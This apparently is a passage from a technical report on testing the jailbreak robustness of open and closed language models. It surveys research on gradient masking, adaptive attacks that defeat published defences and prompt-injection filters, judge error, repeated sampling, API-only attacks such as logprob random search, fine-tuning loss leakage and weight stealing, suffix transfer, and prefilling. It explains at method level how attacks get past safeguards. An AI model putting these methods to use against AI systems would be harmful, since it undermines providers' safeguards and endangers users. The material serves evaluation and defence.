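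Cakar and colleagues point out that Gemma 3 has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, about twice that of Llama 3, and that Soft-GCG has to learn a number for every token at every position. That may make the whole Gemma 3 family harder to attack with this method, but it cannot explain why the attack succeeds less often on the larger models, because all the sizes share the same vocabulary. Larger models may resist better, or they may need a longer search than the 500 steps that Cakar and colleagues ran with their limited computing power. If the attack never succeeds on a larger model, a developer would have to extend the search and try other methods before treating the result as a sign of strength.

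## Judging whether a gradient test was strong enough

A search may find no working suffix because none exists or because the search was poor, and the success rate alone does not show which. Researchers who attack image classifiers faced this problem well before anyone attacked chat models, and evaluators of language models have borrowed many of their methods.

### When the gradient misleads the search

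A defence can make the gradient useless without removing the weakness, an effect known as gradient masking. In the toy model with *w* = 3, the loss is (3*x*)² and the search starts from *x* = 1. Suppose a defence rounds *x* to the nearest whole number before the model uses it. The loss is then 9 for every *x* between 0.5 and 1.5, so the slope is zero and a gradient search stays at *x* = 1. The weakness remains, because the loss is zero at *x* = 0.4, and random guessing would find such a point sooner than a gradient search would.

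*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) was the first full statement of the problem. Athalye and his colleagues studied nine defences for image classifiers from one machine-learning conference, all meant to withstand attackers with white-box access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of those completely and one partly. Some of the seven included a step with no usable slope, like the rounding above. Others added randomness, so each gradient described only one random draw. The rest ran such a long chain of computation that the slopes shrank towards zero or grew extremely large.

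The attacker can work around each of these. To get past rounding, the attacker runs the model unchanged but computes the gradient as if the rounding step did nothing. In the toy model the slope is then 18 again, and moving *x* by 0.05 times the slope takes it from 1 to 0.1, which rounds to zero. To get past randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. One defence resized and padded every picture at random, and its designers had dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack left the classifier right on 32.8% of pictures, but Athalye and colleagues reduced that to zero by averaging gradients.

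If a method without gradients beats GCG on a language model, the GCG result understated the risk. This does not prove that a defence is masking the gradients, because gradients on text are only a rough guide even without a defence.

### Attacking the defence along with the model

As a remedy, Athalye and colleagues recommend an adaptive attack, which the tester designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works. If the defence is a detector, for instance, the tester adds the detector's score to the loss to search for text that both unlocks the model and passes the detector. They also reject artificial limits on computing power, since they don't think a defence becomes more robust by making an attack take ten seconds instead of one.

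Most tests of language-model defences still fell short of this in 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. They used four methods, which were an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites its most promising attempts, a public contest with over 500 participants, and GCG. They chose the attack to suit each defence, and used GCG on only one.

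That one was RPO, which adds an optimised protective prompt to block jailbreaks. GCG succeeded against it in 96% of cases and reinforcement learning in 98%. Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Reinforcement learning succeeded in every case against two of them, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The search raised the success rate against the third, MetaSecAlign, from a reported 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel checks whether a text stops a model from repeating a secret key. The trained attacker got past this check and made the target model do a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

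The remaining seven defences protect against prompt injection in assistants that use tools such as email and calendars. The table compares a fixed attack template with the adaptive search on two models.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed template | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed template | GPT-5 Mini: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks the trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
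| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

In the first row, the fixed template had a 0% success rate against GPT-5 Mini without any defence, but the search still broke the model in three-quarters of cases. A developer who had added any of these defences and rerun the template would have seen 0% again and might have credited the defence for it.

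Some of the defences lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini, though Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs of the search would raise it again. PIGuard resisted the attack best on Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. The study left out designs that fix the assistant's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack could not have worked against them in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is therefore strong evidence against these 12 defences but weaker evidence about defences in general.

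People did better than the search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one contestant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. This compares the combined results of many contestants with a single run of the search. The best individual who tried all 29 scenarios succeeded in 75%.

### Three losses against JBShield

Work on JBShield, a defence that reads the model's hidden states, shows how much an adaptive test depends on its loss. JBShield gives each prompt one score for harmful content and another for resemblance to a known kind of jailbreak, and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. Its designers reported a 0% success rate for adapted GCG attacks on Llama-3-8B, but did not describe in detail the loss they used.

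Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, kept GCG's token-swapping method and tried three losses on 100 HarmBench requests. The first only pushed the hidden state away from the refusal direction, and six of its 98 suffixes both drew a harmful answer and escaped detection. The second left out refusal and targeted the detector's scores. Its best version lowered only the harm score, and half of its 94 suffixes succeeded on both counts. The third combined the refusal term with the square of the harm score, and 53.4% of its 88 suffixes succeeded.

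These percentages are shares of the suffixes that each search produced. The second and third losses both succeeded for 47 of the 100 requests, so adding the refusal term seems to have gained little. A tester who had stopped after the first loss would have put the success rate at 6%. The later losses did better because they targeted the right score. The jailbreak score stayed above its threshold for every suffix from the third loss, but JBShield needs both scores to be high, so lowering the other was enough. When Derya and Sunar recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of examples, the attack still succeeded at rates from 43.6% to 64.1%. It succeeded for 30.7% of suffixes against the part of JBShield that corrects the hidden states instead of just flagging the prompt.

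Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement, RTV, which checks hidden states at three layers and five token positions for unusual patterns. It caught all 164 prompts from their attack on JBShield, and their best attack adapted to RTV succeeded only 7% of the time. That 7% is best read as a lower limit on an attacker's success rate. The searches used an average of 514 of the 600 steps allowed, so most of them ran out of steps. RTV also caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, a method in which a second language model rewrites the request in fluent prose, and an attacker who knew this would presumably start from such prompts.

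### Scoring the answer instead of its opening

A search can also fail because it optimizes for the wrong objective. The usual loss favors an agreeable opening, regardless of what the model writes next. Even TAO-Attack, which adds penalties, still optimizes for a fixed opening in its first stage.

*ECHO* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops the opening and uses no gradients. It makes small changes to the wording of a request, lets the model answer in full, and uses a scoring model called HarmSig to rate how harmful the answer is, from 0 to 1. The versions whose answers score highest go into the next round. HarmSig has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 29,744 answers rated by three larger models.

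To isolate the effect of the score, Wu and colleagues ran the same search on Llama-2-7B-Chat with four different scores and 100 requests. The HarmBench judge rated the attack successful for 1% of requests with random scores, 2% when the score counted words shared with the request, 8% when it was the probability of "Sure, here is", and 59% with HarmSig, which took no longer per request. The comparison did not test GCG, whose gradient search can change the opening of the model's answer far more than small edits to the wording can. Still, it suggests that an evaluator who runs GCG should generate full answers for many of the candidate suffixes and use those to choose a suffix, since the one with the lowest loss may not give the most harmful answer.

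Across five open models, ECHO succeeded for 75% to 89% of requests, while no earlier method in the comparison exceeded 65%. Those figures are based on the best of 25 saved answers per request, after up to 1,000 queries. With one answer per request, ECHO still led on four of the five models, but on Gemma-3-12B it succeeded for 53% of requests, while a simple method that flips the text of the request succeeded for 65%.

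A search that optimises a score can exploit the score's mistakes. Nasr and colleagues' trained attacker earned high scores by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. Wu and colleagues checked their automatic scores by having two people rate 200 of ECHO's answers without seeing those scores. The raters counted 70.5% and 72.5% of the answers as successes, compared with 71% for the HarmBench judge.

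### How judges err

Judges do not usually agree that closely. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three open models and scored them with three judges. The first judge looked for refusal phrases, the second was a trained classifier, and the third was a Qwen3 model that rated whether an answer refused and how specific and convincing it was. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% with the first judge, 62.7% with the second and 2.7% with the third. On one of the models, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English. GCG on Qwen3-8B scored 74%, 24% and 28% with the same three judges.

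The classifier was not consistently stricter or more lenient than the Qwen3 judge. For an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, the classifier gave a success rate of 0%, while the Qwen3 judge gave 37.3%. Without human labels, nobody can tell which was right.

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 study, supplies such labels. People labelled 6,642 answers that four open models had given under five kinds of attack. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, common automatic judges did little better than chance. Panels of judges were also unreliable, sometimes agreeing almost unanimously on the wrong label. The sample includes only answers that a first judge had already marked as harmful, so it leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The finding therefore applies to reported successes, and it gives considerable reason to doubt them.

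Judge error can also create differences between models that do not exist. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected result of a test with one answer per request as

measured rate = TPR · *a* + FPR · (1 − *a*)

where *a* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose an attack truly succeeds half the time on two models. If the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model's answers, the measured rate is 0.46. With 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, it is 0.60. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. An evaluator who compares models or defences therefore needs human labels for a sample of answers from each one.

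### How attempts add up

Most benchmarks count a request as broken if any of the attacker's tries succeeds. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

An attack that works 5% of the time will succeed at least once in 50 tries about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50), compared with about 40% for ten tries. The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated tries. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers, 50 tries will produce a false success for about 39% of requests.

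Published comparisons have given attacks different numbers of answers per request. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which a method that varies the sampling settings scored 89% on Llama-2-13B-Chat with 392 answers per request, while GCG scored 31% with one. When they sent unaltered requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a very high randomness setting, the judge counted at least one answer as a success for 83% of requests, but they say many requests in that set were not harmful. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same model 50 AdvBench requests 100 times each at an ordinary setting. Repetition succeeded on every request when they checked the answers for refusal phrases, and on half when they used the Qwen3 judge. Any elaborate attack should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of answers.

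The formula applies to a single request, so using it with an average over many requests can mislead. If half the requests have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is again 5%, but 50 tries at each request will succeed on only about half of them. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates how the chances vary between requests. From 100 tries per request, its method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The paper also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text did worse than a trained attacker on the first try but better by the fifteenth. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes earlier work's finding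 that success follows a clean power law, so forecasts far beyond the measured number of tries remain uncertain.

The number of tries to report depends on the attacker. Someone with a private copy of the model can try thousands of times, whereas someone who hides instructions in an email may get only one chance before the recipient notices.

### Signs that a test was too weak

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients, and some of the items below adapt them to language models. A test can be weak even when none of these signs appear. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that a defence can mask gradients without showing any of the original five.

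- Plain repetition, random changes or another method without gradients succeeds more often than the gradient attack.
- Success does not rise with longer suffixes or more steps, or most searches were still running when they reached the limit.
- An attack on the embeddings, with no limit on the vectors, fails on some requests.
- The testers used only a fixed list of known attacks, or their loss leaves out the defence.
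- They tried a single loss, or chose suffixes by the opening of the answer without reading the rest.
- The judge looks only for refusal phrases, or nobody checked it against human labels for this model and this attack.
- The report omits the number of tries per request, or compares attacks that had different numbers.
- The tries were nearly identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of tries, which should give a figure close to 1.

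## Comparing with an attacker who has only an API

An attacker who can only send text to an open model may also break it, so a high success rate against the model does not mean that publishing the weights caused the problem. To find out how much the weights add, a developer has to measure how often text-only attacks succeed. Some providers also give outsiders grey-box access, through token probabilities or a fine-tuning service.

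### Rewording and persuasion

Every provider has to return text, so attacks that need only text are the hardest to block. The simplest is to reword the request. When adversarial suffixes failed on GPT-3.5 in 2023, a member of Zou's team spent up to 30 seconds rewording the readable part of each prompt and got nearly all of them to work.

More elaborate methods disguise the request as another task, such as completing a program, or have a second language model rewrite it. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 16 such methods on six models through their APIs. CodeChameleon, which disguises the request as a coding task, succeeded for 56.3% of requests on average, with one query per request. GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 4.7% of requests on average across the 16 methods, but to 41.8% under the most successful one. For Claude Sonnet 4, the average was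 11% and the highest rate was 68%. The highest rate is more relevant because an attacker can choose the method that works.

The results also depend on which assistant model does the rewriting. Against Qwen3-8B, one method succeeded for 27% of requests with one assistant and 61% with another. The best assistant was Vicuna-13B, an old open model that never refused to help, whereas GPT-5.2 refused for 14% of requests. An open model with weak refusals can therefore help someone attack other models, even if its gradients are useless against them.

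Hong and colleagues sent each request in a single message. In a conversation, an attacker can start with innocent questions and escalate, split the request into harmless-looking parts, or reword it after a refusal. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) compared single messages with conversations on eight open models, using only text, as an API customer would. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products.

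| Model | Success with one message | Success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average success rate rose from 13.1% for single messages to 64.2% for conversations, and each model's rate rose by a factor of 1.7 to 8.5. Part of this increase may not be due to the conversational format itself. The requests differed, since the single messages were 1,024 prompts drawn at random from Cisco's own database, while the conversations pursued 96 set aims with five strategies. Five to ten turns also give an attacker more tries than one message. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by then, both wrote the attacks and decided whether they had worked.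 It is also unclear how many conversations each rate is based on, because the study reports 499 across all the models, but 96 aims with five strategies would take 480 for each model.

The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but the rate rose on every model, so a developer who tests only single messages will probably underestimate the risk. Chang and colleagues attribute Gemma's low rate to Google's emphasis on safety. But Gemma is also by far the smallest model tested, with one billion parameters, and may just have failed to follow the conversation. The researchers tested no closed models, so their results can't show that open models are easier to persuade.

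### Random search with token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used these probabilities instead of gradients to search for a suffix. They put each request into a handwritten template and added a suffix of 25 filler tokens. At each step they changed a few neighbouring tokens at random and kept the change if it made the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure".

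Suppose the model that refuses to write poems about geese starts its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.001. If a random change to the suffix raises this to 0.004, the log probability rises from −6.9 to −5.5 and the search keeps the change. Most random changes don't raise the probability, so the search can take up to 10,000 steps. Andriushchenko and colleagues shortened it by starting from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request.

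"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" tested 50 requests from AdvBench and counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest score for harmfulness. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, a prompt template alone succeeded for none of the requests. Adding a suffix found by random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting the search from suffixes that had worked on other requests raised it to 100%. Other researchers had reported 54% on this model for GCG, which needs access to the model's weights. Random search did better with less access, probably because the template gave it a better starting point.

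R2D2, a model trained specifically to resist GCG, shows how misleading a gradient test can be. In an earlier benchmark, GCG succeeded against it for only 6% of requests. Andriushchenko and colleagues reached 12% with their usual template and search. A template that included a sample answer for the model to imitate succeeded for 90% without search and 100% with it. The two studies used different requests, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

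Random search stops working if the provider withholds probabilities, as Anthropic did. OpenAI returned them for only the 20 most likely tokens, which made little difference because the template could usually get "Sure" into the top 20. Noise was more of a problem, because GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities for the same query even with all the settings fixed. If the probability of "Sure" varies between 0.003 and 0.005 when nothing has changed, a rise from 0.004 to 0.0045 could be noise rather than an improvement. The search still succeeded for 96% of requests on that model.

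Withholding probabilities did not protect Claude, because Anthropic's API let customers write the start of the answer. When this was combined with the template, the judge counted every request as a success on all the Claude models tested, up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it was wrong about some of Claude 2.1's answers.

### Using a local model to save queries

GCG needs the gradient only to make a shortlist of token swaps, which it then checks by running the model. In *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024) made the shortlist with an open model on their own machine and sent only the most promising candidates to a closed model's API. They needed probabilities from the API to compute the loss, but no gradients.

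The goal was to make a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo output 574 harmful strings word for word. The attack succeeded for 79.6% of them with at most 10 cents of API use per string, and for 86.0% with at most 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80. For 28% of the strings, no search was needed because the model tended to continue any text that the prompt repeated. The local model was Mistral 7B without refusal training. An attack built on it alone would have been useless because it had no refusals to overcome, but it could still help choose candidate prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

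A test on Vicuna-7B comes close to measuring how much the weights help a search. Hayase and colleagues again tried to make the model produce exact strings. Suffixes built entirely on the larger Vicuna-13B never worked on Vicuna-7B. Using the 13B model to shortlist suffixes and the 7B model to check them succeeded for 38.8% of strings. Using the 7B model for both, which requires its weights, succeeded for 79.1%. Having the weights therefore roughly doubled the success rate compared with having only the model's probabilities and a related model. But Vicuna is an old model, and these searches allowed nearly 400 times as many queries as those on GPT-3.5, far more than most API customers could send unnoticed.

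A provider can make this attack more expensive after release. In September 2023, OpenAI stopped returning the probabilities of tokens in the prompt, and in March 2024 it blocked one way of reconstructing them. Hayase and colleagues write that attackers could still infer these probabilities in May 2024 at a significantly higher cost, while Andriushchenko and colleagues write that the change made the attack ineffective. The developer of an open model can't withdraw access to token probabilities after releasing the weights.

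In nearly every attempt, Hayase and colleagues also evaded two classifiers that screen text for harmful content, OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard. A provider can't assume that its filter is robust just because the filter's weights are private.

### Losses from a fine-tuning service

A fine-tuning service trains a closed model on the customer's own examples and usually reports the loss. In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used this loss in place of the one an attacker would otherwise compute from the weights. They submitted candidate prompt injections as training examples, each paired with the output they wanted, and set the learning rate so low that training hardly changed the model. The reported loss then indicated how close each candidate came to producing that output. Google's service returned the losses in shuffled order, but it used the same shuffle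 every time, so the researchers could work out which loss belonged to which candidate.

They took 40 handwritten injections from a public benchmark and searched for tokens to put around them. As a control, they ran the same search with random numbers in place of the losses.

| Attack | Success on Gemini 1.0 Pro | Success on Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten injection | 42.5% | 27.5% |
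| Search with random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search with fine-tuning losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The random search did surprisingly well, probably because each injection was scored by its best result from any step, so a lucky change at any step could raise the score. The losses therefore account for about 21 percentage points on each model, roughly half of the total gain. The attack was weakest with injections meant to send the user to a fake password page, succeeding around 20% of the time on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 10% on 1.5 Flash.

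Each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs, which lasted about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 on 1.5 Flash. All the attacks together cost less than $10 because Google did not charge for fine-tuning at the time. Labunets and colleagues say a provider could not tell these jobs from ordinary ones.

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the problem in November 2024. In April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate and began to require at least four examples per batch, so that customers could no longer link a loss to a single example. They doubt that such limits are a good general remedy, because legitimate customers also benefit from low learning rates and detailed losses. At the time, some other providers' settings did not rule out the same attack.

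### What the provider can take away

The usual countermeasures affect these attacks very differently. The last column of the table is based mostly on judgement, since none of the studies tested what happens when a provider closes the attacker's account.

| Attack | If the provider withholds probabilities | If it limits queries | If it bans accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording and conversation | No effect | Little effect on methods that need one query; more on those that need many tries | The attacker needs a new account but can reuse prompts that worked |
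| Random search | The search cannot run directly | A search of up to 10,000 steps may end too early | The attacker can continue from the last suffix, but many similar queries are easy to notice |
| Search with a local model | The attacker has to infer the probabilities at a higher cost, if that is possible at all | Success falls, as it did with smaller budgets on GPT-3.5 | Much the same as for random search |
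| Fine-tuning losses | No effect; limits on learning rate and batch size matter instead | The 90 jobs per injection take longer | Bans are hard to apply because the jobs look ordinary |

Labunets and colleagues ran into no rate limits and pointed out that an attacker could use several accounts. A provider therefore needs to look for patterns across accounts as well as within each one. None of these measures affects an attacker who has downloaded the weights.

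### Recovering part of the weights

Token probabilities can also reveal some of a closed model's weights. The model computes its scores for the next token by multiplying its last hidden state, a list of *d* numbers, by a matrix *W* with one row for each entry in the vocabulary. All the scores, of which there may be 100,000, therefore depend on only *d* numbers. In a toy model with four tokens and *d* = 2, any three lists of scores are linearly dependent, meaning that at least one is a weighted sum of the others. An outsider who collects more than *d* lists from a real model can find *d* by counting how many are linearly independent, and can also work out *W* up to an unknown change of coordinates.

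Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20, they recovered the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, and also found the value of *d* for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The method recovers only the last layer, whereas an attacker needs every layer to run the model or to compute gradients for its input. Some providers have since stopped returning probabilities or return only a few.

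### Why an attack on one model can work on another

An attacker who has only an API can avoid nearly all of the provider's limits by building the attack on a different model and sending only the finished text. This works when the refusal mechanisms of the two models are similar.

Suppose two models measure signs that a request is about geese (*x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃) and refuse if a weighted total is above 1.5. Model A computes 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, and model B computes 2*x*₁ + *x*₃. If each sign is 1, both totals are 3 and both models refuse. A suffix that lowers *x*₁ to 0 reduces both totals to 1, so both models comply. A suffix that lowers *x*₂ to −1 also reduces A's total to 1 but leaves B's at 3. An attacker who can see only A's loss cannot tell which suffix will also work on B.

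Researchers have several theories about why separately trained models have so much in common. Work on images suggests that models learn the same patterns from their data, which are useful for prediction but easy to disturb. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found that jailbreaks transferred better between language models that represented inputs in similar ways. It also tested this by distillation, training one model on the answers of another. Attacks built on the first model transferred better to the second after this training than before it. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, and it means that an outsider may be able to make a better stand-in for a closed model by training on its answers. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) looks for the cause in the models' activations, building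 on the earlier finding that refusal depends largely on one direction in them.

### When transfer works and when it fails

Zou and colleagues tested suffixes built using Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, against the closed models of 2023. The table gives the success rates for 388 requests.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
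| Suffix built on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix built on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| At least one of several suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The rates in the last row come from trying several suffixes on each request, including a long one made by joining three others. The long suffix alone succeeded for 79.6% of requests on GPT-3.5 but 24.2% on GPT-4. The shorter suffixes in the table worked for fewer than half the requests on every model. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also checked eight answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any of them was a success.

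Vicuna was trained on answers from ChatGPT, so Zou and colleagues thought that suffixes found using Vicuna might transfer to GPT-3.5 for the same reason that attacks transfer between a model and its distilled version. They warned that the lower success rates on Claude 2 might therefore reflect a poor match with Vicuna more than better protection. They also found that success on the closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, as would be expected if the later steps exploited peculiarities of the open models.

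Later results on closed models vary widely. Andriushchenko and colleagues built suffixes on GPT-4 and sent them to Claude with their handwritten template, making several tries. This succeeded for every request on Claude 3 Sonnet and 96% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for none on Claude 3 Opus or Claude 2.1. The template may account for some of the success. In the 2026 tests of prompt injection, Qwen's suffixes very rarely succeeded on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but this doesn't show how well those models would resist an attack built on a distilled copy.

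Attacks transfer better between similar models, but they don't always transfer well between models that share a name. Hayase and colleagues lost little effectiveness when they used the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna to guide attacks on the 33-billion version, but the 7-billion version was a poor guide to both. Injections built on Gemini 1.5 Flash succeeded in 89.0% of cases on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 85.5% for those from the search with random numbers, so the optimisation added only 3.5 percentage points.

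Transfer is least reliable when the attacker needs a particular output. Hayase and colleagues took suffixes built to produce exact strings on one open model and tried them on another. The suffixes never worked in any of the four pairs of models they tested. An attacker who wants an assistant to issue one specific command may face the same difficulty, whereas someone who wants general compliance will accept many different answers.

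Attacks on image classifiers show a similar pattern. A picture made to fool one classifier often fools another, but rarely makes the second one choose the wrong label the attacker wanted. With a few thousand queries to the target, attackers can get the label they want nearly 100% of the time. These results may not carry over to chat models that accept pictures. If a chat model uses a public vision encoder, an attacker can work on the encoder directly and may not need to transfer an attack from another model.

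### Closed and open models under the same attacks

Hong and colleagues also tried their 16 text-only attacks on five open models and compared the results with those for the six models they reached through APIs. They sent the same 100 requests to every model, with no added defences, and had GPT-4.1-mini judge the answers.

| Share of requests | API group | Open group |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer without an attack | 10.3% | 36.0% |
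| Became harmful under attack | 20.4% | 21.2% |
| Stopped being harmful under attack | 4.2% | 20.3% |
| Harmful answer under attack | 26.5% | 36.8% |

In each column, the first figure plus the second minus the third gives the last, apart from rounding. The open models gave more harmful answers under attack because they also gave more without one. The attacks produced new harmful answers at about the same rate in both groups.

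The open models were also much more likely to stop giving harmful answers when attacked, but this did not make them safer. Many of the attacks rewrite the request as code, scrambled text or a picture made of characters, which a small model may not understand. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of the plain requests but only 24.8% under attack. Under attack, it sometimes returned nothing.

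The similar rates of new harm understate the difference between the two groups, because they are shares of all requests and the open models gave fewer safe answers at first. Among the requests that the models first answered safely, the rate of new harm was about 23% for the API group and 33% for the open group.

The API group also includes DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public. Its rate under attack was 49.2%, the highest of all 11 models. Regrouping the models by whether their weights are public gives a rate under attack of 22.0% for the closed models and 38.9% for the open ones. New harm is 17.1% for the closed models and 23.8% for the open ones.

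This still does not isolate the effect of publishing the weights. Four of the five models in the original open group have only six to eight billion parameters, and the groups also differ in training and in how providers serve the models. The closed models ranged from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 46.1% for ByteDance's Doubao, a wider spread than the gap between the groups. Hong and colleagues chose the 100 requests because they had been unusually easy or hard to get answered in an earlier test, so the rates don't indicate how often ordinary attempts succeed.

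On the open models, they also ran four attacks that need local access. The best of these succeeded for 72.2% of requests, compared with 84.6% for GPTFuzzer, a text-only method that repeatedly rewrites prompts. GCG succeeded for only 8.2%, but it ran with a batch size of 1 instead of the usual 512 trials per step, so that figure doesn't measure how well gradient-based attacks can work. The comparison still shows that an evaluator can't assume an attack is stronger because it uses more access.

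### Setting up a fair comparison

To find out what an attacker gains from having the weights, an evaluator should keep the model the same and change only the access. This is straightforward with an open model, because the evaluator can run it behind an interface that returns only text, then add token probabilities, then a fine-tuning service, and finally give the attacker the weights. Any difference between the results then cannot come from the model's size or training.

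Whether an open model is riskier than a closed one depends on what the attacker faces. An attacker using a closed model faces the whole service, including its filters, query limits and account bans. If a company has built a product on an open model, an outsider faces that company's filters and limits too, so the two products can be compared directly. Someone with a private copy of the open model faces only the model itself. Testing a closed model with its filters off shows the provider how the model itself behaves, but overstates what customers can obtain.

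The evaluator should send every system the same requests, first without an attack, to separate existing compliance from the harm the attack adds. The same judge should rate all the answers, with the same kind of input each time. Hong and colleagues gave the HarmBench judge the same saved answers twice. It rated 83% to 94% of them harmful when given the attack text with the answer, but 3% to 18% when given the original request instead.

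The budget should include queries, money, time and the number of accounts, because an attack that needs 10,000 messages is less practical against a monitored service than one that needs a single message. For an attacker with a private copy of the model, the main costs are computing and labour.

The evaluator should also spend the same effort adapting the attack to each system. Andriushchenko and colleagues developed a template on GPT-3.5 that succeeded for none of their requests on GPT-4o. A template written for GPT-4o succeeded for 72%, and for 100% once they added random search. If they had used only the first template, GPT-4o would have looked far safer than it was.

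## Testing whether refusals hold when the attacker runs the model

Someone who runs the model can interfere with its answer directly instead of rewording the request. Evaluators commonly imitate this in three ways. Prefilling takes a few lines of code, abliteration takes some ordinary runs of the model and one edit to its weights, and fine-tuning takes brief further training. It makes sense to start with prefilling, because a model that fails that test offers little protection against anyone who downloads it.

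### Fixing the first words of the answer

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on to the end. Suppose the test model that turns down poems about geese starts with an agreeable opening only 2% of the time, but after such an opening it writes the poem 95% of the time. If it never writes the poem after a refusal, then

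p(poem) = p(agreeable opening) · p(poem | agreeable opening) = 0.02 · 0.95 = 0.019

Prefilling sets the first factor to 1, so the chance of a poem rises to 0.95. The refusal training affected almost only the opening, which the attacker now writes. If the developer had also trained the model to break off after agreeing, lowering the second factor to 0.1, prefilling would produce a poem only one time in ten.

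*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) tests how well 50 recent open models from six providers refuse harmful requests when an attacker has written the start of the reply. The researchers, from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, used 23 strategies, most of them new. They used an uncensored copy of Gemma 3 to write the openings for 20 of these. With five versions of each strategy, they tested every model on 115 openings for each of 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

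Two guard models scored the answers without seeing the prefilled words. One rated how much an answer would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and the other gave a yes or no. The main results count an answer as a success only if it got at least 4 from the first and a yes from the second. Struppek and colleagues read some of the answers and found a few misjudged in each direction. They did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct.

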